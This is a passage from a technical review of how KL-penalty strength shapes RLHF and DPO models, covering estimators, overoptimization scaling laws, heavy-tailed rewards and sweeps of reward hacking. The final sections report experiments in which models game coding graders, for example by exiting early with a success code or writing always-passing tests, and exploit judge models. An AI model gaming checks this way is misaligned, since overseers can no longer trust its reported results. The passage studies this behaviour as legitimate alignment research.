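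Two training procedures can have the same ideal optimum and still produce different models. For example, a developer using *reference resets* trains at strength β for a fixed number of steps, makes the current model the new reference policy, and repeats. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. After k rounds, the combined factor is e^(kr/β), the same as for a single run at β/k with the original reference.

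*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) tested this equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In theory, five rounds at β = 0.3 with resets are equivalent to one run at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two procedures had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was considerably higher with resets. If both had reached the shared optimum, they would have produced the same policy and the same gold reward, so at least one had not reached it.

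None of the fixed β values tested matched the resets for the smallest Pythia model. The table shows how often the gold model scored each model's summaries higher than the reference summaries, with β tuned separately for runs with and without resets.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with resets | DPO | DPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
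| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets improved reinforcement learning for three of the four models and made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. In their runs, the gradient was large at the start of each round and shrank after the proxy reward had leveled off. As the gradient shrank, so did the proxy reward model's errors on the current model's responses, so the next round started where the proxy was more accurate. Longer rounds also gave better results, as expected if this explanation is right. However, their formal argument assumes continuous actions, and text is discrete.

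Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation. The equivalence between k rounds at β and one run at β/k holds for an exact KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues added an estimate of the penalty to the training loss, and the common estimators do not give the exact KL gradient when used this way.

### How estimators change the penalty

Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current model. Two common estimators are

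$$K1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho .$$

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence when averaged over the model's own responses. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. The developer can either subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

An estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. A penalty in the loss accounts only for the first effect, and a penalty in the reward accounts only for the second. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

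| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Exact | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL for each token | Stable |

When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient is the gradient of the response's log-probability, which averages to zero over the model's own responses because the probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty therefore doesn't pull the model towards the reference policy on average, and a larger β only adds more noise. As expected, the stable runs of this kind performed much like runs with no penalty. An evaluator who swept β with this setup would be comparing effectively unpenalized runs with different amounts of noise.

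K3 in the loss is popular because it is part of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. K3 in the loss penalizes the *forward KL*, which has the reference policy as its first argument. This penalty is large when the model stops giving responses that the reference policy gives, but small when the model adds responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

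The difference can greatly shift an entry point. Suppose each response is a single token, and an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than every other response. Under the forward KL, the optimal exploit rate is about 1 − β for any β not too close to 1, however rare the exploit was under the reference model.

| Exploit rate at the optimum | β with K1 in the reward | β with K3 in the loss |
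|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.072 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.062 | 0.10 |

With the level set at 10%, putting K3 in the loss makes the entry point more than ten times as high, and the exploit then becomes common gradually instead of abruptly. These figures are for optima, whereas a real run could reinforce the exploit only after sampling it. The figures would also differ for longer responses, because K3 in the loss applies the forward KL to one token at a time.

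In Shah and colleagues' experiments, K1 in the reward also gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%.

In an older experiment, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at β = 0.02 with several estimators of the KL penalty in the reward, and measured the KL divergence from the reference policy over the full vocabulary. The divergence stayed lowest with K1 and grew faster with K3. With no penalty, it was about six times as high as with K1 after 180 steps. It also kept rising during training under every estimator, so β = 0.02 did not correspond to one distance from the reference policy.

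Reward scaling can also change the penalty's effective strength. GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, that standard deviation is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%. If the penalty is in the loss, the division enlarges the reward signal but not the penalty, so the effective β falls by a factor of about five as the pass rate rises from 50% to 99%. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this by using a version of GRPO without the division.

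Large training runs are often *asynchronous*, meaning that an older version of the model generates the responses while training continues. In these runs, none of the four combinations gives the exact KL gradient. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized asynchronous runs that were unstable without a penalty. If a sweep includes β = 0, a collapse at that end could therefore be caused by outdated responses rather than the reward.

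### When β varies or is absent

Early RLHF did not use a fixed β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, describes the controller from the first paper to apply RLHF to language models. The developer chooses a target KL, D*. After each update, the controller compares the model's current KL, D, with the target and adjusts β:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \frac{D}{D^*} - 1 .$$

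The controller clips the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target KL is 5 nats and the model's KL is 8, the relative error is 0.6, so the controller clips it to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the KL stayed that high, β would double after 35 updates. If the KL were too low, the controller would lower β, allowing the model to move further from the reference model.

Runs with the same KL target but different random seeds end up at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. A developer who varies the target gets a series of models with different KL budgets, and should record the β that each run produces. If β has settled by the end of a run and the model has converged, the final β shows roughly where the model lies on the path. If β is still changing, the model doesn't correspond to any single strength.

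Developers later returned to small fixed values of β, and many recipes for training reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without it. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and coauthors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. In long tasks like these, the more pressing problem is drift between the model that generates the responses and the model being trained. Newer methods limit this drift by ignoring tokens on which the two models differ too much.

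Limits on this kind of drift cannot replace β as an index of the family, because they restrict each update but still let the model move any distance over many updates. In the argument about resets, each update is penalized at strength β for moving away from the latest model. The ideal result after k updates is then the optimum for β/k relative to the original reference, so for a given β the number of updates sets the total distance.

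Without a penalty, the objective does not favor any particular mixture of the responses tied for the highest reward, so the training process determines which mixture the model learns. The learning-rate results of Li and colleagues are an example, since all of those runs had β = 0.

Unpenalized models don't necessarily drift without limit. Lambert reports evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find solutions close to the starting model. In one unpenalized run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the KL rose and then fluctuated, so even the achieved KL might not put the checkpoints of such a run in order. To study a regularization path for a recipe without a penalty, a researcher would have to add one, and the resulting models might behave differently from the one the developer released.

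### Independent runs, warm starts and hysteresis

The simplest sweep starts every run from the reference policy. The runs are then independent, so a chance event in one does not affect the others. A warm-started sweep starts each run from the model trained at the neighboring β, which may save training steps but can carry over whatever that model learned. If the run at β = 0.1 happens to learn an exploit, all later runs start with it, and the exploit can look like a stable property of the path even though it arose by chance in one run.

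Ackermann and colleagues ran something close to a warm-started sweep, keeping the original reference policy and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds of one run. The ideal optimum in each round was the same as with reference resets. The schedule gave clearly better results than a fixed β, but it did not match the resets. In Pollanen's DPO test, training first at a stronger penalty made the model worse at logic questions. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a warm start is harmless or that its effect always goes in the same direction.

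Warm starts also shift the ideal optimum if the training code uses the starting checkpoint as the reference policy, because the inverse strengths t = 1/β then add up. Training at β = 0.1 and then at β = 0.05 from the new reference gives t = 10 + 20 = 30, so the ideal optimum is the one for β of about 0.033, not 0.05.

To test for hysteresis, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Start from the reference policy and lower β in stages, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, keeping the original reference throughout.
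2. Start from the final model and raise β through the same values.
3. Train independent models at each β for as many total steps as the staged runs needed to reach it, and repeat all three procedures with several seeds.
4. Compare the behavior rates at each β. Where the downward and upward runs differ by more than the variation between seeds, continue training both at that β.

If the gap closes with further training, the models were lagging behind the change in β. If it persists after reward and KL have leveled off, that is better evidence of hysteresis. The independent runs help separate the effect of the route from the effect of extra training.

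Rare exploits may produce a gap between the downward and upward sweeps even though the ideal path has none. As β is lowered, a run near the reference policy may never sample an exploit whose reference probability is one in a million, so the exploit may appear late or not at all. As β is raised, the starting model may already use the exploit often, so the penalty has many examples to act on. If the exploit earns 1 more unit of reward, its ideal rate at β = 0.1 is still about 2%. For such a behavior, the upward sweep might better estimate the ideal entry point, while the downward sweep would show whether training is likely to discover the exploit.

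### What a sweep should hold fixed and report

Every run in a sweep should use the same reference policy, prompts, reward scaling, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and KL estimator, and apply the estimator in the same place. Every run should also train the same weights. Sun and colleagues trained only 0.2% of their model's parameters, and they suspect this limited its drift even without a penalty. If a developer tunes the learning rate separately for each β, the sweep no longer isolates the effect of the penalty. Repeating part of the sweep at a second learning rate would show whether the entry points move.

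Models with weaker penalties usually have to move further from the starting model to converge, so they may be less converged than the others after the same number of steps. Researchers should report results at a common number of steps and again after proxy reward and KL have leveled off. If a behavior's rate is still changing after they level off, its entry point is provisional.

The achieved KL should be measured on fresh responses from each model to the same set of prompts. K1 and K3 both work for this measurement, even where they give the wrong gradient in training. The KL should also be labeled as per response or per token, since 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats for a 200-token response.

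Researchers need several seeds at each strength to tell a real change from noise. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, varied the KL strength for two reinforcement learning algorithms and plotted the final reward against the achieved KL. On the ideal path, reward can only rise with KL, but their curves went up and down. They attribute this mostly to noise in training. Each run took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, which limited how many repeats they could run. Averages alone can also mislead, as the 2% to 56% range in the multiplication task shows, so researchers should publish the result for each seed.

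Reward and KL can be used to check whether the models in a sweep lie on the ideal path, where proxy reward rises by β for each extra nat of KL. Between models trained at β = 0.1 and 0.05, the gain in reward divided by the gain in KL should therefore lie between 0.05 and 0.1. A ratio clearly outside this range means that at least one model is not at its optimum, or that the effective penalty differs from the stated one. The check cannot detect a shift in probability between responses with equal rewards, such as honest and hacked solutions that both pass the tests. To find such a shift, an evaluator has to compare the relative odds of these responses in the trained model and the reference policy for each prompt.

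## How proxy and gold reward change along the path

Proxy reward can only rise along the ideal path as β falls. Gold reward may rise, level off or fall, depending on where the reward model is wrong, so researchers have to measure it. In most experiments, average gold reward rises at first and then falls. Results differ on how soon the fall begins and whether a KL penalty is the best protection against it.

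### The first overoptimization laws

Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to gold reward in 2022. Their gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the proxy reward models learned from up to 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let the starting policy's gold reward be 0. The two laws are

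$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients a and b, which Gao and colleagues write as α and β, differ by method and reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then held up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The ideal path suggests why the square root of KL is a natural scale. For small t, gold reward rises by about t times its covariance with the proxy reward, while KL rises by about t²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward. Eliminating t gives a gain of

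$$\sqrt{2}\;\rho\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\; d,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and σ_gold is the standard deviation of the gold reward. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the gain follows this straight line however far the policy moves. Random noise in the proxy therefore makes the line less steep but does not bend it downwards.

Gao and colleagues draw a similar distinction using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute part of the lost gain to noise ("regressional Goodhart") and most of the eventual decline to responses unlike those the reward model learned from ("extremal Goodhart"). For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

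Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\, d_{\text{peak}} .$$

Gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL at which it peaks for best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times that KL for reinforcement learning.

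For example, suppose b = 0.2 for both methods, with a = 0.8 for best-of-n and a = 0.5 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they reproduce the paper's findings that reinforcement learning uses more KL and reaches a higher peak.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | **0.80** | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
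| 16 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20.1 | – | **0.90** |
| 49 | – | 0.78 |
| 148 | – | 0 |

With best-of-n, gold reward peaks at about 147 samples per prompt and would return to zero at 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve is nearly flat around its peak, and gold reward stays within 14% of the maximum from 9 to 49 nats. Lowering b from 0.20 to 0.15 moves this peak from 20 to 106 nats, so a peak beyond the measured data is hard to predict.

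In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimization before gold reward began to fall. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues think it probably fails there. It is therefore a poor guide to the part of the path where the KL penalty is strong.

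### Penalized runs and checkpoints

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs, because adding one raised the proxy reward at a given KL without raising the gold reward.

If this result holds, a developer can use the checkpoints of one unpenalized run to find the KL at which average gold reward peaks, but not the β that leads to it. On the ideal path, β is the slope of proxy reward against KL, but the unpenalized checkpoints lie below that path, so the developer would still need a few penalized runs to find a β whose run ends near that KL.

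The result also may not generalize. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the "unpenalized" runs had some regularization. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. In later experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, resetting the reference policy raised gold reward at a similar proxy reward, so the training procedure can change the relation between the two.

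### Sweeps of direct alignment algorithms

*Direct alignment algorithms* such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tested three algorithms, each with seven values of β. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset.

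The three algorithms differ in their loss. Let m be β times the bracket in the DPO loss, which measures how far the model has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response. DPO uses −log σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops falling at m = 1. IPO uses (m − 1)², which rises again once m exceeds 1. The IPO loss for a pair is therefore lowest when the log-odds have shifted by 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1.

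For all three algorithms, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The 1B models reached much higher KL at the same β and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than the other two, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, their best-of-n law, which is quadratic in d (the square root of KL), fitted about as well, so the sweep is weak evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning law.

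Models with weak penalties often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. A sweep that tests only finished models would miss this early peak and could understate how well weak penalties can perform.

To see how much the models exploited length, Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a response's length predicted the change in its log-probability from the reference policy to each trained model. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features of the preference data. If so, padding might appear early on the path, before more complex exploits. But they measured the share of the change that length explains, and length can explain most of a small change without answers becoming much longer.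 Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The paper also notes that DPO may not have a single path, because many policies can minimize its loss at the same β. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the first two are equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset compares those two twice, with each winning once. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the model keeps the first two equally likely, whether it gives each of them half the time or almost always gives the third response, which no rater has seen. The KL-regularized objective has one optimum at each β because it assigns a reward to every response, whereas a finite set of comparisons leaves most of those rewards undetermined. When the researchers repeated DPO on a small artificial problem at β = 0.1, the probability of unseen responses varied considerably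 between runs.

A more recent sweep found no decline. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs and a judge model labels them, to train models to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes on stories, then rated the policies on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a score. Of the five values of β from 0.1 to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest peak rating, at 1,122, compared with 357 for the largest, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

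This does not contradict the earlier sweep, whose models may have stayed on the rising side of the curve. The recorded KL was only about 0.06 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.89 at β = 0.002, although these values are smoothed and only a rough guide. A developer with this sweep would know that β = 0.002 scored higher than 0.1 on the gold model, but not how much further they could safely lower the penalty.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

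A reward model trained on few comparisons should be easier to overoptimize, but the 2022 experiments did not yield a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward scales as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Their model is simple. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the reference policy picks among them without regard to reward. The gain Δ over the reference policy then satisfies

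$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

The proof combines two upper bounds. The first comes from the KL budget. The maximum of the KL-regularized objective over all policies is β log Z, which equals μ + σ²/(2β) for a normally distributed reward. The gain Δ of a policy within K nats of the reference is therefore at most βK + σ²/(2β). This bound holds for every β and is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

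The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected advantage of that draw is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when K and M are large.

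Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt. With 600 comparisons, the data support a gain of at most 2.3σ, and raising the KL budget above 2.6 nats doesn't help. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 4.2σ and 8.7 nats, so the possible gain less than doubles with 500 times as much data. If the proxy reward is also normal with standard deviation σ, the KL penalty strengths that correspond to these budgets are 0.44σ and 0.24σ. Under this model, a developer who collects far more data should relax the penalty only moderately.

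To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. Reweighting the samples with the ideal-path formula gave similar results. The square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, and for 95% to 96% when random errors changed about a third of the gold model's labels.

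The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two functions are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. The evidence for √(log M) was stronger with the larger proxies. √M and M fitted much worse in every case.

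The researchers did not train a policy in these experiments. They selected or reweighted 8,192 samples, which cannot produce a new response, so very rare exploits had little chance to appear. The experiments mainly test the dependence on data, because the researchers chose the best n for each proxy.

The theorem gives a ceiling that levels off, but it does not explain why gold reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy reward of each response is the best estimate of its gold reward given the data. Average proxy and gold reward are then equal under every policy, so overoptimization cannot occur. Real reward models lack this property, and the point where their gold reward starts to fall has to be found by experiment.

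### When small KL gives no protection

In all of these laws, KL limits the damage an imperfect reward can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this limit can fail completely if the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of rewards above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy.

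Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except that it receives a reward above x with probability 10/x. These cases contribute at least 10 to its average reward. The table gives the KL for two reference distributions. Rewards exceed x with probability 1/x² in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−x) in the light-tailed one.

| x | New probability of exceeding x | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
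|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, a policy needs less KL to obtain a huge reward very rarely than to obtain a large reward often. If the tail is light, extreme responses are so improbable under the reference policy that the KL stays near 10 nats.

If the reward is heavy-tailed and has no upper limit, the factor Z_t is infinite for every t above 0, so there is no ideal model at any β. Real models have a limited response length and therefore a highest possible reward, but the path can still be useless. Suppose an exploit has a reward of 1,000,000 and a reference probability of 10⁻¹², while the rewards of other responses differ by about 1. By the threshold formula for the ideal path, the exploit reaches a rate of 50% at β = 36,000. That penalty is far too strong to let the balance between ordinary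 good and bad answers change, so the exploit would take over before the model had improved in any other way.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that average true quality can grow without limit as β approaches 0. This happens when the proxy reward is the sum of true quality and an error, both are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit. The important assumption is independence, which the researchers say real reward models seem to violate. Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimization, since gold reward fell in the earlier three-answer example even though every reward was between 0 and 3.

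The evidence suggests that current reward models are mostly light-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on random sequences of tokens and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores were close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL by 13 nats, and it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

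Random samples provide little evidence about extremely rare responses, and a different search might find worse ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point to an attack that finds nonsensical token patterns with abnormally high rewards. They agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves the order of the responses unchanged but stretches the gaps between high scores. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256, while a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

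They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at β = 1. With the altered rewards, proxy reward generally kept rising with KL, while gold reward rose and then collapsed. The tails may not be the only cause, because the transformation also enlarges high scores while β stays the same, which could weaken the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues obtained more stable results by replacing KL with a *Rényi divergence*. The version of order 2 is

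$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The order-2 divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so a large increase in a rare response counts for much more. In the heavy-tailed column above, the KL falls towards zero, but the order-2 divergence is about 4.6 nats in all three rows. For orders from 2 to 10, gold reward typically rose and then leveled off. Penalizing the order-2 divergence also defines a different path, because the optimal policy gives no probability to responses whose reward is below a threshold. Behaviors can therefore disappear completely, as variables do in the lasso.

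### Pessimistic reward models

Another approach is to fix the reward model instead of limiting the policy. As Lambert notes, a KL penalty is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF in 2026. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that the KL penalty excludes good policies that are far from the reference, and that a sufficiently cautious reward model makes it unnecessary.

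Their method fine-tunes an ordinary reward model. At each step, best-of-64 sampling finds the responses that the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers those scores relative to the scores of a fixed reference policy's responses, while a second term keeps the model accurate on the human comparisons. Lowering a high score increases this second term if the comparisons support the score; otherwise, the score falls. This produces a *pessimistic* reward model, which gives responses low scores when the data doesn't support high ones.

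The researchers then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter judge compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
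| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a very poor policy, while the pessimistic one led to the best of the four. That best policy was 114 nats from the reference, so a high KL does not by itself mean that a model has overoptimized. But it beat the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. Pessimism did better on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known, scoring 98.3% compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

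Xu and colleagues tested small models on two narrow tasks, and the table compares only one penalty strength with no penalty. A stronger or weaker penalty might have changed the ranking. Their method also has an adjustable weight on accuracy relative to pessimism. Changing that weight would produce another continuous family of models, and we could also ask which behaviors appear at which settings in that family.

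### What an average reward curve hides

Most of these results are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts can look very different. For example, Gao and colleagues list the answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" that have the highest proxy reward as n increases.

| Samples drawn (n) | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
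| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also prefers "pothole" to the correct answer, "sponge". An error that the gold model shares with the proxy, or makes on its own, does not show up as overoptimization.

A policy with a high gold rating can also have an obvious defect. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. The gold model compared one story with another, so it could not directly penalize repetition across prompts. Counting identical openings at each β would have revealed the repetition.

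Changes in different behaviors can also cancel out in the average gold reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats overoptimization as the combined effect of separate exploits, including padding, sycophancy and fabricated reasoning. Suppose sound answers have a gold reward of 1, padded answers 0.5 and answers with fabricated evidence −3. One model pads 40% of its answers and fabricates nothing. A second, trained with a weaker penalty, pads 8% and fabricates evidence in 4%. Both average 0.8, so the curve would be level between them despite the increase in fabrication, the more serious behavior.

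The curve peaks where the harm from growing exploits catches up with the benefit from growing good behaviors, so even the peak does not mark an entry point. In the three-answer example, 9% of answers were already exploits by then. How common exploits are at the peak depends on how harmful they are. An exploit that the gold model rates only slightly worse than a good answer can become very common before the average turns down, and an exploit that is rare enough may never change the average measurably.

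## When reward hacking and misalignment appear in sweeps

Finding where a behavior appears and disappears requires measuring how often it occurs at several KL penalty strengths, not just tracking average reward. Several studies from 2026 do this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment. In most of them, broad misalignment became rarer as the penalty grew. Reward hacking often persisted at every strength tested, and a few problems became more common under a stronger penalty.

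### Reward hacking in coding tasks

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open-weight models. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose graders had three known loopholes, including ending the program early with a code that signals success. The system prompt described the loopholes in detail and asked the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and using the required reasoning format earned 1.

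All four models learned to hack under most of the three regularization strengths, β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the researchers also tried β = 0.1 and several descriptions of the loopholes. Lower values of β made this model learn to hack sooner and more consistently.

The ideal path helps explain why hacking was so widespread. Suppose a hack earns 4 points more than a failed attempt, and the reference policy uses it once in a million attempts. The threshold formula puts the 50% point at β = 4/13.8, or 0.29, which is above every strength in the sweep. This is only a rough guide, because algorithms of this kind usually rescale rewards within each group of responses. But it suggests that all the tested strengths were past the ideal entry point, and that the sweep mainly measured how β affects the speed of learning. A run at β = 0.1 that has not started hacking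 by its last step may just need more steps.

Hacking also sometimes disappeared during a run. In the main sweep, one 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and then stopped. In another run, on a different set of problems, the reward collapsed to nearly zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly. An evaluator who tested only one checkpoint from such a run could place its β on either side of an exit point, depending on the checkpoint.

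In some tasks, a penalty strong enough to suppress hacking also removes the benefit of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) counts a response as a hack if its solution is wrong and it defines a test function that always passes. Without regularization, the hacking rate reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. A larger KL weight reduced hacking but also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. We would expect this if the grader rewards correct solutions and hacks equally, since the ratio of correct solutions to hacks on the ideal path is then the same at every β.

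In other experiments, the penalty had little effect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. By the scores of a larger judge, used as the gold standard, the policies exploited the training judge to a similar extent at every weight. If a strong enough penalty prevents this exploitation in this setup, its weight is probably above 0.1.

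*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trains models in environments where they can gain reward through loopholes in a system of rules. A KL penalty changed their behavior only marginally. The researchers also varied the deductions in the reward from zero to 20 times their original size, but the models kept finding loopholes that satisfied the modified rules.

### Hacks that the reasoning leaves out

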